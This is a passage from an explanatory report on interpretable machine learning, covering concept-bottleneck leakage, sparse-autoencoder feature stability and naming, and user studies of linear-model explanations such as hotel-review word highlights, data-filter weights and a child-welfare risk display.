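Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, accepts that leakage can do harm but argues that trying to eliminate it is a mistake, because concept lists are usually incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles will struggle if "scales" is not on the list. Labelling every relevant property is expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which ones a task will need. Lists written by language models have gaps too, since the concept-based models that use them tend to be less accurate than standard networks.

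If the concepts do not determine the answer, a model restricted to them cannot be accurate. The missing information has to reach the label predictor some other way, which is leakage as defined above. Users generally want accurate models, so a model without leakage would often be useless to them.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* requires the unnamed part of the model's internal description to contain whatever the picture reveals about the label beyond the named concepts. *Localisation* requires the useful information about each named concept to be in the part that an intervention changes. To encourage both, he adds a training penalty based on how badly the label predictor does when true values replace all the named scores. This trains the label predictor to take the named concepts from their own places, and the unnamed part has to supply only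 the rest.

He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. His hybrid model had 22 named activations and 500 unnamed ones, and he compared it with an independently trained model that had only the 22 named ones.

| Measure | Hybrid model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct species | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| AUC for the named concepts | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| Top five weights shared with an independent model | 4.3 of 5 | 4.5 of 5 |

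The last row compares the five largest weights for each species. Although the hybrid model had 522 activations available, its top five were almost the same as the independent model's. The top fives of two independent models with different random starts overlapped only slightly more. Without the added penalty, the overlap was 2.0. Interventions also helped the hybrid model more.

Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that nobody has stated a measurable sense in which such a model is less interpretable. He adds that partial explanations are still useful and that experts often give them. In his view, a model without leakage would explain no more and be wrong far more often.

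The results refute the claim that leakage always ruins interventions or concept accuracy. They are less convincing as a defence of transparency. The hybrid model was right on at least a quarter of the photographs that the independent model got wrong, presumably because of the unnamed activations in most cases. A reader would see five sensible concepts at the top of the list but could not tell what the other 500 terms contributed. The independent model's answer is often wrong, but a person can add up all 22 terms and see how the scores led to it.

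In another experiment, he trained a network with the added penalty but never trained it to predict any concepts. Its accuracy improved when he replaced 22 of its internal values with true concept values, even though the original values had predicted the concepts much less well (an AUC of 80.8%). A model can therefore respond properly to corrections even when its own scores measure the concepts poorly.

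### Correcting only some of the concepts

The added penalty measures performance after someone has corrected every named concept. A busy doctor or birdwatcher is more likely to correct two or three. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, a later paper with Espinosa Zarlenga among its authors, examined what happens on the way. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts $S$ as

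$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing$$

where $R_S$ is the model's average loss after the corrections and $R_\varnothing$ its average loss before any. A positive value means that accurate corrections made the predictions worse.

They proved that benign leakage, as Espinosa Zarlenga had defined it, does not rule this out. They constructed cases in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, but correcting the concepts does arbitrarily large harm. The label predictor may have learned to compensate for the encoder's mistakes. If the encoder usually labels the wings of a certain brown-winged species black, the label predictor can learn to identify that species from "black" together with a particular unnamed activation. Correcting "black" to "brown" then removes the combination it relies on.

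To see how often this happens, they trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 concepts improved the predictions slightly on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model was at some point worse than with no corrections. A further penalty, which applies whenever one more correction increases the loss, reduced this share to 51.4% and left species accuracy at about 78%.

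The increases in loss were small. The largest along each order averaged 0.0054 with the first penalty alone and 0.0004 with both, whereas correcting every concept in a model with neither penalty raised the loss by 0.0198. However, these figures are averages over many photographs, so a single prediction can change from right to wrong while the average hardly moves. Harm was also more common when the concept list left out more of what determines the species, which Espinosa Zarlenga considers normal.

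### Four claims about transparency

Calling a concept bottleneck model transparent can mean any of four things:

- A person can read the last step, from the concept scores to the answer.
- The concept scores are accurate.
- Each score carries only information about its named concept.
- A person can inspect the route from the raw input to the score.

The evidence supports the claim about the last step if the label predictor is linear and has no unnamed inputs. But even a linear predictor can be hard to read. The bird model has 112 terms for each of 200 species, so a reader would need a sparser version to understand more than one prediction at a time. The x-ray model of Koh and colleagues doesn't meet the linearity condition because its label predictor is a small neural network. When they replaced it with a linear one, interventions helped less, and they could not explain why.

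Concept scores can be accurate when people have provided good labels. An error of 3.4% means about four wrong concepts per bird photograph, and the labels used to measure it assume that all birds of a species look alike. Machine-written concepts have to be checked for accuracy one by one, and a phrase such as "heaviest living species of bovid" describes nothing visible in the picture.

At least for models trained the ordinary way, the experiments contradict the claim that a concept's score carries information only about that concept. A birdwatcher can judge whether a bird's wings are black, but not whether the score should be 0.6 or 0.9, and the label predictor may depend on that difference. Minimal models come closer to making the claim true, but they lose accuracy when the concept list is incomplete.

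None of these methods lets a person inspect how the pixels produce the score, because the encoder is still a deep network with millions of weights. Covering a bird's tail or rearranging playing cards can show which parts of a picture affect a score, but only for the changes that the researchers thought to try.

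## Experiments on learned features without human labels

Concept bottleneck models need a list of concepts with labelled examples, and such lists are usually incomplete. The alternative is to let an algorithm look for recurring patterns in a network's internal activity and to name them afterwards. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the first network's activity using a few features from a large dictionary.

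Classifiers built on the features can be fairly accurate, and many of the common features reappear when researchers repeat the training. The features' names are less reliable because each is a guess based on a handful of examples.

### Encoding, reconstruction and sparsity

A single unit of a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so it makes a poor primitive. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual explanation, which is that a network represents more features than it has units. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's activity, and only a few features are active at a time.

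Let $a$ be the list of numbers in one layer after the network has read a token. The sparse autoencoder turns it into features $z$ and then tries to rebuild it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The dictionary is much longer than the original list. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, turned the 2,304 numbers in a layer of the language model Gemma 2 into 73,728 features. Training minimises

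$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises activity. Some newer versions drop the second term and simply keep the $k$ largest features.

Suppose the activity is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activity perfectly with values of 3 and 4 for the first two features, or with a value of 5 for the third alone. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 with two features and 0.5 with one, so training favours the single feature.

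This formula contains no term for meaning. Unlabelled data alone cannot determine a single description of the data, as Locatello and colleagues proved for independent factors. An added assumption is needed, and here it is sparsity. Researchers hope that the features that allow a short description are also ones a person would recognise.

### A restaurant review in features instead of words

The word weights in the earlier restaurant example classified "The food was not good" as praise. A developer could instead run the review through a language model, pass the activity at each token through a sparse autoencoder, and record each feature's highest value in the review. The features and numbers below are invented.

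| Feature | Suggested name | "The food was not good" | "Good food and friendly staff" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | food | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 845 | praise that the writer denies | 3.0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 1306 | friendly service | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |

The complaint scores −4.5 and the praise 2.5, so a cutoff of zero classifies both correctly. Feature 845 might also respond to "I would not for a moment call this delicious", a negation that no 2-gram covers. However, the value 3.0 comes from two networks whose computations nobody can follow.

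*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a classifier of this form to detect machine-written text. After each training step, the program moves every weight a small distance towards zero, stopping at zero if the weight would otherwise cross it. If the distance is 0.01, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.49 and a weight of 0.004 becomes exactly zero, which removes that feature from the model.

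### Accuracy against ordinary probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes on sparse-autoencoder features outperform probes on the raw activity. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They recorded the activity of the language model Gemma 2 at the last token of each text. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a sparse logistic regression to them.

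The feature probes were compared with ordinary logistic regression and four other standard methods, all applied to the raw activity. For each task, the researchers chose the standard method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. They then repeated the selection with feature probes among the options to see whether the test AUC improved. With plenty of training data, a feature probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test AUC fell slightly. Adding feature probes did not help when examples were scarce or when one class was rare. In separate comparisons, ordinary logistic regression outperformed feature probes on average when some labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts.

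The choice of baseline mattered a great deal. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, feature probes at the last token beat the other methods on 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when they used each feature's highest value over the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probes combine tokens too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, argues that more favourable results from other groups need not contradict these, because the studies differ in how they combine tokens, select features and choose baselines.

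A transparent model only has to perform nearly as well as an opaque probe, as the word classifiers did on news topics. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) gives an idea of the gap, using artificial activity whose true features are known. Probes trained with labels identified the features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88.

Readable features helped Kantamneni and colleagues find a fault in their data. One feature separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops. In that dataset, the generated texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones more often in a space. A reader can see that a detector based on this feature would be unfair to people who punctuate carefully. But the researchers also found the same pattern by looking at which tokens most activated an ordinary logistic regression.

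### The same data from another random start

If a feature is to serve as a column in a table, it matters whether another developer with the same data would get the same column. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on one layer of Pythia, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and processed the same text in the same order. They differed only in their random initial weights.

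They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once with the directions that detect a feature and once with the directions that rebuild the activity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner and a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

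By this test, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. The share was 30% for a larger dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Dictionaries trained with the penalty on activity were more stable than those that keep the $k$ largest features.

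A threshold of 0.7 is also generous, since it allows angles of up to about 46 degrees. The blends of size and brightness in the earlier disc example lay at 45 degrees to the original factors, so they would have narrowly counted as matches.

A feature with no close match in the other run can still look sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an accuracy test. Its nearest counterpart in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Two developers could therefore produce convincing tables for the same task with different rows. The rule lists in the Broward County experiments also changed between runs, but they changed in where an age band ended, and the age column stayed the same.

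### Results on stability from 2026

Later work shows that the unstable features are mostly the less important ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one run reappeared in the others. On average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred in nearly all of them or almost none. This average isn't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the dictionaries were half the size and the researchers compared only the directions that rebuild the activity.

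The unstable features, which rarely recurred, tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their machine-written descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues then switched off a set of stable features and, separately, four times as many unstable features to compensate for the unstable ones' lower activity. Removing the unstable features did much less damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions.

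The unstable features together spanned a space that recurred across runs, even though the individual features did not. As with the discs, the plane is fixed but the axes within it can turn. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs, kept those that recurred most often, and built a new dictionary from them. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activity nearly as well as an ordinary one. A developer who wants durable columns could select features in the same way, but would have to train several autoencoders.

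Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a reason to expect such recurrence. They prove that if a network's activity consists of sparse combinations of basic features, larger and larger dictionaries recover more and more of those features, starting with the most common. They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents a single word for the pair. The word shortens descriptions of the pair, but describing a tree alone still takes at least as many words as before.

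The experiments tested the prediction on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had about 131,000 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, while principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, mostly produced no shared features. The theorem assumes rather than proves that basic features exist, and the experiments varied the dictionary size and the training text but not the random start. The results still weaken the view that the features are mainly an accident of training.

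The features a dictionary learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one type of dictionary for Gemma 2 reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the full version did, but only 2% of its features strictly matched the full version's. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Scores for the features' descriptions did not rise steadily with more data, and in several settings they fell. Good reconstructions and good descriptions are therefore not evidence that a feature will recur.

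### How a feature gets its name

Dictionaries contain too many features for people to describe by hand, so a language model usually does it. In Korznikov and colleagues' procedure, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 of the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. A second copy of the model then receives only the description and 100 new passages. Half of them activate the feature, at varying strengths, and half are random passages that do not. The second copy predicts which passages activate the feature, and its accuracy is the description's score, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

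A hypothetical feature shows how the name can be too narrow. Its 15 strongest passages all come from customers demanding refunds, so the model names it "refund demands". But only 30% of the passages that activate it are refund demands, and the weaker ones concern tax rebates and library fines. In the test, classifying passages by this name gives the right answer for 15 of the 50 activating passages and all 50 random ones, for a score of 0.65. The score would have been perfect if the tester had drawn the activating passages only from the strongest ones.

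A name that is too broad is harder to catch. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 of a million passages, and its name fits all of them but also fits 1% of the rest, or 9,990 passages. Among 50 random passages, the name produces half an error on average, so it scores about 0.995 on the test. Yet the feature is active in only 9% of the passages that fit the name. This matters for a transparent model because the reader starts from the text and wants to know what value the model should have used.

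Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature described as "mentions of living rooms" identified English texts that mention living rooms with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations the AUC was 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase for "living room" at all. Another feature identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who read that description in a table would have wrongly removed a useful input.

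Better example images help a model name learned features accurately. The image method in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* gives the naming model ten images that activate a feature and ten that don't, five of which closely resemble the activating ones. The naming model still gave some features of a skin-lesion model names about skin tone, probably because it misread the highlighting that marked the relevant region.

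Feature names can also score highly when a sparse autoencoder has learned little. Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders whose dictionary directions had to stay close to their random starting values. Their feature names scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 after normal training. In an artificial test with 3,200 known features, three of four types of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained 71% of the variation in the activity. The fourth type recovered 43%.

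Korznikov and colleagues treat this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. It matters more for attempts to explain the original network than for the search for primitives. A classifier can use a feature that reliably responds to deadlines even if the feature's direction is close to random, as long as people can predict its value. But such a feature isn't evidence that the language model itself has a separate feature for deadlines.

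### Models built on discovered features

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* builds a complete image classifier, called M-CBM, from features that a trained network has already learned. It starts from these features because concepts chosen in advance may not predict the answer well, or may be impossible to learn from the pictures, whereas the network has already found patterns that work. A sparse autoencoder extracts these patterns and GPT-4.1 names them. Since "a concept name is only a hypothesis", GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 pictures for each name, and a new layer learns to predict those labels. A sparse linear model gives the answer from this layer's predictions rather than directly from the extracted features.

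The researchers compared methods at equal sparsity, requiring five concepts, on average, to account for at least 95% of the total size of the contributions to a class's score.

| Pictures | Original network | M-CBM | Best rival with concepts written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions, 7 types | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

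M-CBM also predicted its own concepts better than the rival did, with an AUC of 90.0% on birds against 62.0%. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $44 for the 278 bird concepts. In one mistaken diagnosis, the model detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" in a skin lesion, and setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

However, leakage remains. When the researchers replaced the bird concepts with random words, accuracy dropped clearly when each decision used five concepts but hardly at all when it used ten or more.

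Other recent methods vary this approach. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) takes its features from CLIP and uses a language model to discard descriptions that refer to the background or to something not visible. *AnyBottle* (2026) keeps only the features needed to reproduce another model's behaviour. For text, *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) learns its own dimensions at several layers of a network, without a concept list.

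Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object to adding a sparse autoencoder after training because a feature may help to rebuild a network's activity even if the network doesn't use it to produce its output. They instead built concepts into a language model, Steerling-8B, from the start. Another language model wrote about 500 million short tags for passages of text, and the researchers grouped these into 33,732 named concepts. The names come from the text before training rather than from the network's activity afterwards, but no person had to write the list.

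Just before the model chooses a token, it splits its internal vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, $\hat u$ is a weighted sum of directions for a larger set of unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The score of each possible token is linear in $h$, so it divides exactly into the same three parts. A score of 5 might consist of 3 from named concepts, 1.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder.

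The sum is exact by definition, because $\varepsilon$ is the difference between $h$ and the other two parts. It would still be exact if the named concepts contributed nothing. To guard against this, Madsen and colleagues randomly switch off parts of the remainder during training so that the model relies on it less.

The researchers report that the concepts reduce performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow, and that larger models predict the concepts more accurately. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is strong evidence that a large language model can contain named concepts without becoming much weaker. The researchers do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

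Annotators also read lists of words typical of each concept. In 55% of responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found them incoherent. On a five-point scale of fit, the machine-written names averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators 3.50, and misleading names taken from related concepts 2.72 or less. These ratings show that the machine-written names suit the word lists, but they don't test whether a concept's value inside Steerling-8B tracks what its name describes.

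### Testing a name as a hypothesis

A human-named concept is defined before a model is scored on it. Koh and colleagues could count their bird model's concept errors because people had already recorded which birds have black wings. A discovered feature has no error rate until someone proposes a name for it and labels examples by that name. M-CBM uses GPT-4.1 for both steps, and the result is an ordinary concept bottleneck model with a better-chosen list of concepts.

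For feature 845 in the restaurant example, the test would need reviews in which the feature is strongly active, weakly active and inactive, including near misses such as "not bad". People who can't see the feature's value would judge whether each writer denies praise. The sample would also have to reflect how common each kind of review is, so that the developer could estimate how often a reader would be misled. If people's judgments often didn't match the feature's activity, the developer could rename or drop the feature.

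Even if a feature's name correctly predicted whether the feature is active, it would not explain why the value is 3.0 rather than 1.5. The difference could carry information that the name leaves out, as with the graded scores for black wings.

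## Studies of readers and of systems in use

People can understand every input of a model and still not understand the model or make better decisions with it. In experiments on hotel reviews, participants saw the words a linear model relied on but often could not tell why those words mattered. Researchers who read the word weights of a filter for web text learned a lot about the filter, though not everything it selects. Social workers found the columns of a child-welfare model confusing, even though people had designed them by hand. Doctors have a short, clear score for seizure risk, but a specialist first has to read the patient's brain activity to fill it in.

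### Hotel reviews and the word "Chicago"

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) studied how well people can tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones, with and without help from a model. The study used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half came from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers wrote the other half about imagined stays. A linear model over single words misclassified 44 of the 320 test reviews (86.3% accuracy), and the neural language model BERT misclassified 29 (90.9%).

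To explain a prediction, the researchers highlighted the ten words in the review with the largest weights. Red words counted towards deception and green words towards a genuine review. In one invented review, the red words were "ask", "back", "be", "Chicago", "I", "my" and "will", and the green ones were "on", "that" and "very".

"Chicago" easily meets the working definition of a human-meaningful primitive, since it refers to the same city in every review and anyone can check whether it occurs. Its weight is harder to understand, because the model contains only a number. Lai and colleagues explain that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. This explanation is plausible once someone has pointed it out.

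Few readers worked out unaided why the highlighted words mattered. In a preliminary study, 16 engineering students thought aloud as they judged reviews. All 12 who had learned from highlighted examples were confused about why the words mattered, and they made up reasons to help them remember. One student "can't seem to find a rhyme or reason" for the words. Seven of the 12 just memorised words or matched patterns.

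Three larger experiments followed, each with 480 paid participants randomly assigned to six groups. Every participant judged 20 reviews. In the first experiment, five groups took a tutorial and then worked without help. They were right about 60% of the time, slightly more often than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically clear for only two of the five tutorials. Still, 73.8% of participants called the training useful. The share was 90% for a tutorial that combined written guidelines with examples, though its benefit was not statistically clear.

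In the second experiment, everyone took that tutorial, and the groups received different amounts of help while they worked. Highlights in a single colour made no clear difference. Red and green highlights raised accuracy to over 70%. Adding the model's prediction, the guidelines and a statement that the model was about 86% accurate did not clearly improve on the red and green highlights alone. Participants who saw the prediction could have scored about 86% by always copying it, so on balance they made the answers worse when they departed from it. Of the 320 people who had red and green highlights, 26 beat the model on their own set of reviews, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment. Each person judged only 20 reviews, so some of the 26 may have been lucky.

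The third experiment compared highlights from the linear model with two kinds from BERT. One kind used attention values, which indicate how heavily the network weights each token but not which classification the token supports. The other used LIME, which fits a small linear model to a network's behaviour on variations of one text. People were most accurate with the linear model's highlights and least accurate with the attention values, although BERT was the better classifier.

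Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the differences in accuracy very probably came from what they saw. But the experiments cannot show that anyone understood the model. In the example above, a participant could count seven red words and three green ones and answer "deceptive" without knowing why "my" is a sign of deception. In the third experiment, the linear model's highlights showed its actual weights, while LIME only approximated BERT, so the advantage may have come as much from the accuracy of the explanation as from the simplicity of the model.

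Knowing the reason for a weight would matter most on new data. Lai and colleagues point out that a genuine traveller reviewing a New York hotel might mention "Chicago" as a comparison. A reader who understood why the word had counted as a sign of deception could ignore it there, but one who had only memorised the association would make mistakes. The experiments did not measure this difference, because all the test reviews came from the same 20 hotels.

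### The word weights of training-data filters

Developers of language models discard much of the web text they collect. Running a large neural network on trillions of tokens to choose what to keep would be expensive, so many use fastText, whose classifier amounts to a table of weights for words and word pairs. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* that the developers of Dolma, a large open collection of training text, used fastText to select English pages and remove toxic ones.

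DataComp-LM (DCLM), a 2024 project on training data, has a more ambitious filter, meant to pick out high-quality pages. DCLM used ordinary web text as the examples of low quality and two collections, mostly of questions and answers, as the examples of high quality, without anyone labelling pages for quality. One of the two collections is ELI5, short for "explain like I'm five".

Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, extracted the filter's weights. For each word, they subtracted its score for low quality from its score for high quality. These are some of the strongest entries:

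| Counts towards high quality | Weight | Counts against | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 672 | Comment | −466 |
| Answer: | 620 | Posted | −450 |
| assistant. | 567 | About | −341 |
| Question: | 448 | 2012 | −279 |
| ELI5 | 419 | Questions | −239 |

A reader of the table can see that the filter gives high scores to questions and answers, including exchanges with an AI assistant. The weight of "ELI5" also suggests that the filter partly learned to recognise where its examples came from. But punctuation and word endings create separate entries, so a reader who wants to know how the filter treats questions in general will find "Question:" on one side of the table and "Questions" on the other.

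The pages the filter selected fit this reading. A physics forum, a mathematics question site and Reddit each supplied more than 0.5% of the selected text, and none was among the 15 largest sources in a random sample.

A weight also affects the score more on a short page, because fastText averages over the text. If only single words counted, one "Why" would add 0.67 to the score of a 1,000-word page, roughly doubling the odds of high quality. On a 50-word page it would add 13.4, enough to outweigh much contrary evidence. Short pages are therefore more likely to get extreme scores, which may partly explain why the filter's selections averaged about 2,500 characters, compared with 3,500 in the random sample.

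Shum and colleagues corrected a related fault in their own filter. They noticed that fastText adds an end marker to every training text and learns a weight for it, and that this weight affects short pages more than long ones, so they set it to zero by hand. This repair is easy when each weight belongs to an identifiable entry.

The tables leave out word pairs because unrelated pairs share slots and therefore weights. Shum and colleagues found that removing the pairs from a filter of this kind changed its score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so single words account for most of its behaviour.

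The largest weights can be a poor guide to what a filter selects overall. Shum and colleagues trained a filter, PreSelect, to favour pages whose text stronger language models consistently predict better than weaker ones do. "MIT", "Math" and "Tolkien" have high weights. "COVID-19" has a weight of −304 and "coronavirus" −227, and a health researcher could reasonably object to both. But none of the 50 words with the highest weights suggests that PreSelect favours erotic fiction. Yet 0.45% of the text it selected came from Literotica, a site for such stories, compared with 0.06% of the random sample. The preference presumably comes from many smaller weights, and the researchers could see it only by counting the sources of the selected pages.

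The filter used to select training text affects how well a language model performs. Billion-parameter models trained on the same amount of text averaged 33.4% on seven benchmarks with text selected by PreSelect, 31.2% with text selected by the DCLM filter and 28.1% with text selected at random.

Seo and colleagues trained a fastText filter on the same kinds of examples as DCLM and looked at the pages with the most extreme scores. Many pages given a 0% probability of being high quality were well written, such as an article on companies' donations during the pandemic, while many given 100% were nonsense. They suggest that the filter gave news low scores because news is common on the web but rare in collections of questions and answers. They also suspect that it learned to give high scores to symbols from code and mathematics, whether or not they made sense.

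Shum and colleagues' list offers some support for the first suggestion. One of the entries that counts most strongly against a page is "The" directly after an opening quotation mark, which is how many quoted sentences in news articles begin.

Seo and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their extreme cases don't show how often a filter goes wrong. In their own experiments, a fastText filter trained on different reference texts still improved the resulting language model. But their examples do show that "high quality" is a misleading name for the filter's score, which measures how closely a page resembles two particular collections. A person can therefore understand every word in the table and still misread the result.

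### Four hundred columns in a child-welfare model

In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) found that a model's columns can be hard to understand even when people designed them. In their main example, social workers in a Colorado county decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A linear model gives each case a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated likelihood that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The model has more than 400 hand-made columns, including the child's age, earlier reports and the family's history in court.

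In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) built a display that lists how much each column adds to or subtracts from the score, and tested it with 13 social workers and 12 data or social scientists. The social workers said the list was helpful in 91.8% of the cases they reviewed, far more often than any other part of the tool. But the columns themselves caused confusion; one line read "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

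A linear model needs numbers, so developers usually turn a column with several categories into one yes-or-no column for each category. The display then shows a contribution for each of them. For a linear model, the usual formula is

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar x_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the column's weight, $x_j$ its value for this child and $\bar x_j$ its average over all children. Suppose a child's role in a report can be "alleged victim", "sibling" or "other", with weights of 0.5, −0.5 and 0, and that 60%, 30% and 10% of children have these roles. For an alleged victim, the first column contributes 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2. The second contributes −0.5 × (0 − 0.3) = 0.15, so the display would report that not being a sibling raises the risk.

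The arithmetic is correct, but no social worker would describe a case that way. Because the contributions can be added together, the display can merge the lines into one, "role of child: alleged victim", with a contribution of 0.35. Zytek and colleagues combined columns like this and reworded others, so that "child has siblings: false" became "child does not have siblings". These changes did not affect the model's predictions.

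Better wording could not solve every problem. The display listed missing birth dates for two parents as a reason for lower risk, something one participant "can't imagine is protective". Like "Chicago", this input is clear, and a person can verify it in the file, but its effect is puzzling. A missing date might mean that the family has had little contact with the authorities, but neither the column nor its weight indicates this.

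Zytek and colleagues distinguish several properties that people tend to group together as "interpretable", and illustrate them with a model that predicts a car's top speed.

| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Uses no codes that are unfamiliar to the user | "Colour is blue", but not "x12" |
| Human-worded | Uses the wording that users find most natural | "Colour: blue" instead of "colour is blue: true" |
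| Understandable | Refers to something real that users can reason about | Horsepower, but not normalised horsepower |
| Meaningful | Users have reason to think it is related to the answer | Horsepower, but not colour |
| Abstract concept | Combines several columns into an idea that users know | The car's quality |
| Trackable | Users can find the raw data behind the value | Yearly mileage, shown with the daily records |
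| Simulatable | Users can recalculate the value from the raw data | Total miles per year, but not "yearly miles", which might be an average |

None of these properties guarantees that a column helps a model predict, and a column can help without having any of them. In the car example, the engineered column "x12" is predictive and in the right format, but users can't read it.

Some of these terms had different meanings earlier in this report. Lipton uses "simulatable" for a whole model, but here it describes a single column. "Meaningful" here concerns the link between an input and the answer, which is not part of the working definition of a human-meaningful primitive. "Chicago" and the missing birth dates satisfy that definition, but many readers would not find them meaningful in this narrower sense.

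Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features. Of the 49 that claimed to produce such features, only 18 defined them. Only one of the 106 papers measured the interpretability of features directly by testing users.

The child-welfare study identifies kinds of confusion that a benchmark would miss, but it does not show how common they are or whether removing them improves decisions. The finding that most of the confusion came from the columns is the researchers' own judgement after a year of working with the county. When asked why they trusted a prediction, social workers most often said that the score agreed with their own view of the case. To protect families' privacy, the researchers paired real written reports with artificial column values. Some participants complained that the two did not match, but the experiment may have caused the mismatch, not the model.

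The social workers had five to ten minutes per case. When they disagreed with a score, they tended to ignore it, and they did not try to correct the model the way Daniel's lawyer could correct a rule list. A family's lawyer with more time might use the same columns differently.

In other projects, Zytek and colleagues found experts who could pick out patterns for themselves and preferred raw data to summary columns. Security analysts learned more from the original network logs than from summary counts, and doctors wanted to see the full heart-rate trace alongside its average.

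### A seizure score that needs a trained reader

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Like a photograph, it reaches a computer as a long list of numbers without fixed meanings. The 77th reading from one electrode might fall on a sharp wave in one patient and between waves in the next. A neurologist instead looks for patterns such as sharp waves, wherever they occur in the recording.

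The 2HELPS2B score uses these patterns to estimate the risk of seizures in critically ill patients, who can have seizures without visible signs. Its name abbreviates the items it scores. According to the University of Wisconsin's *New clinical tool identifies patients likely to have seizures*, the researchers developed the score with RiskSLIM, Ustun and Rudin's algorithm for building scoring systems.

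| Part of the name | Entry | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A pattern that repeats more than twice per second | 1 |
| E | Epileptiform discharges, which are abnormal bursts typical of epilepsy | 1 |
| L | Discharges that recur at regular intervals on one side of the brain | 1 |
| P | "Plus" features, meaning additional rhythmic, sharp or fast activity | 1 |
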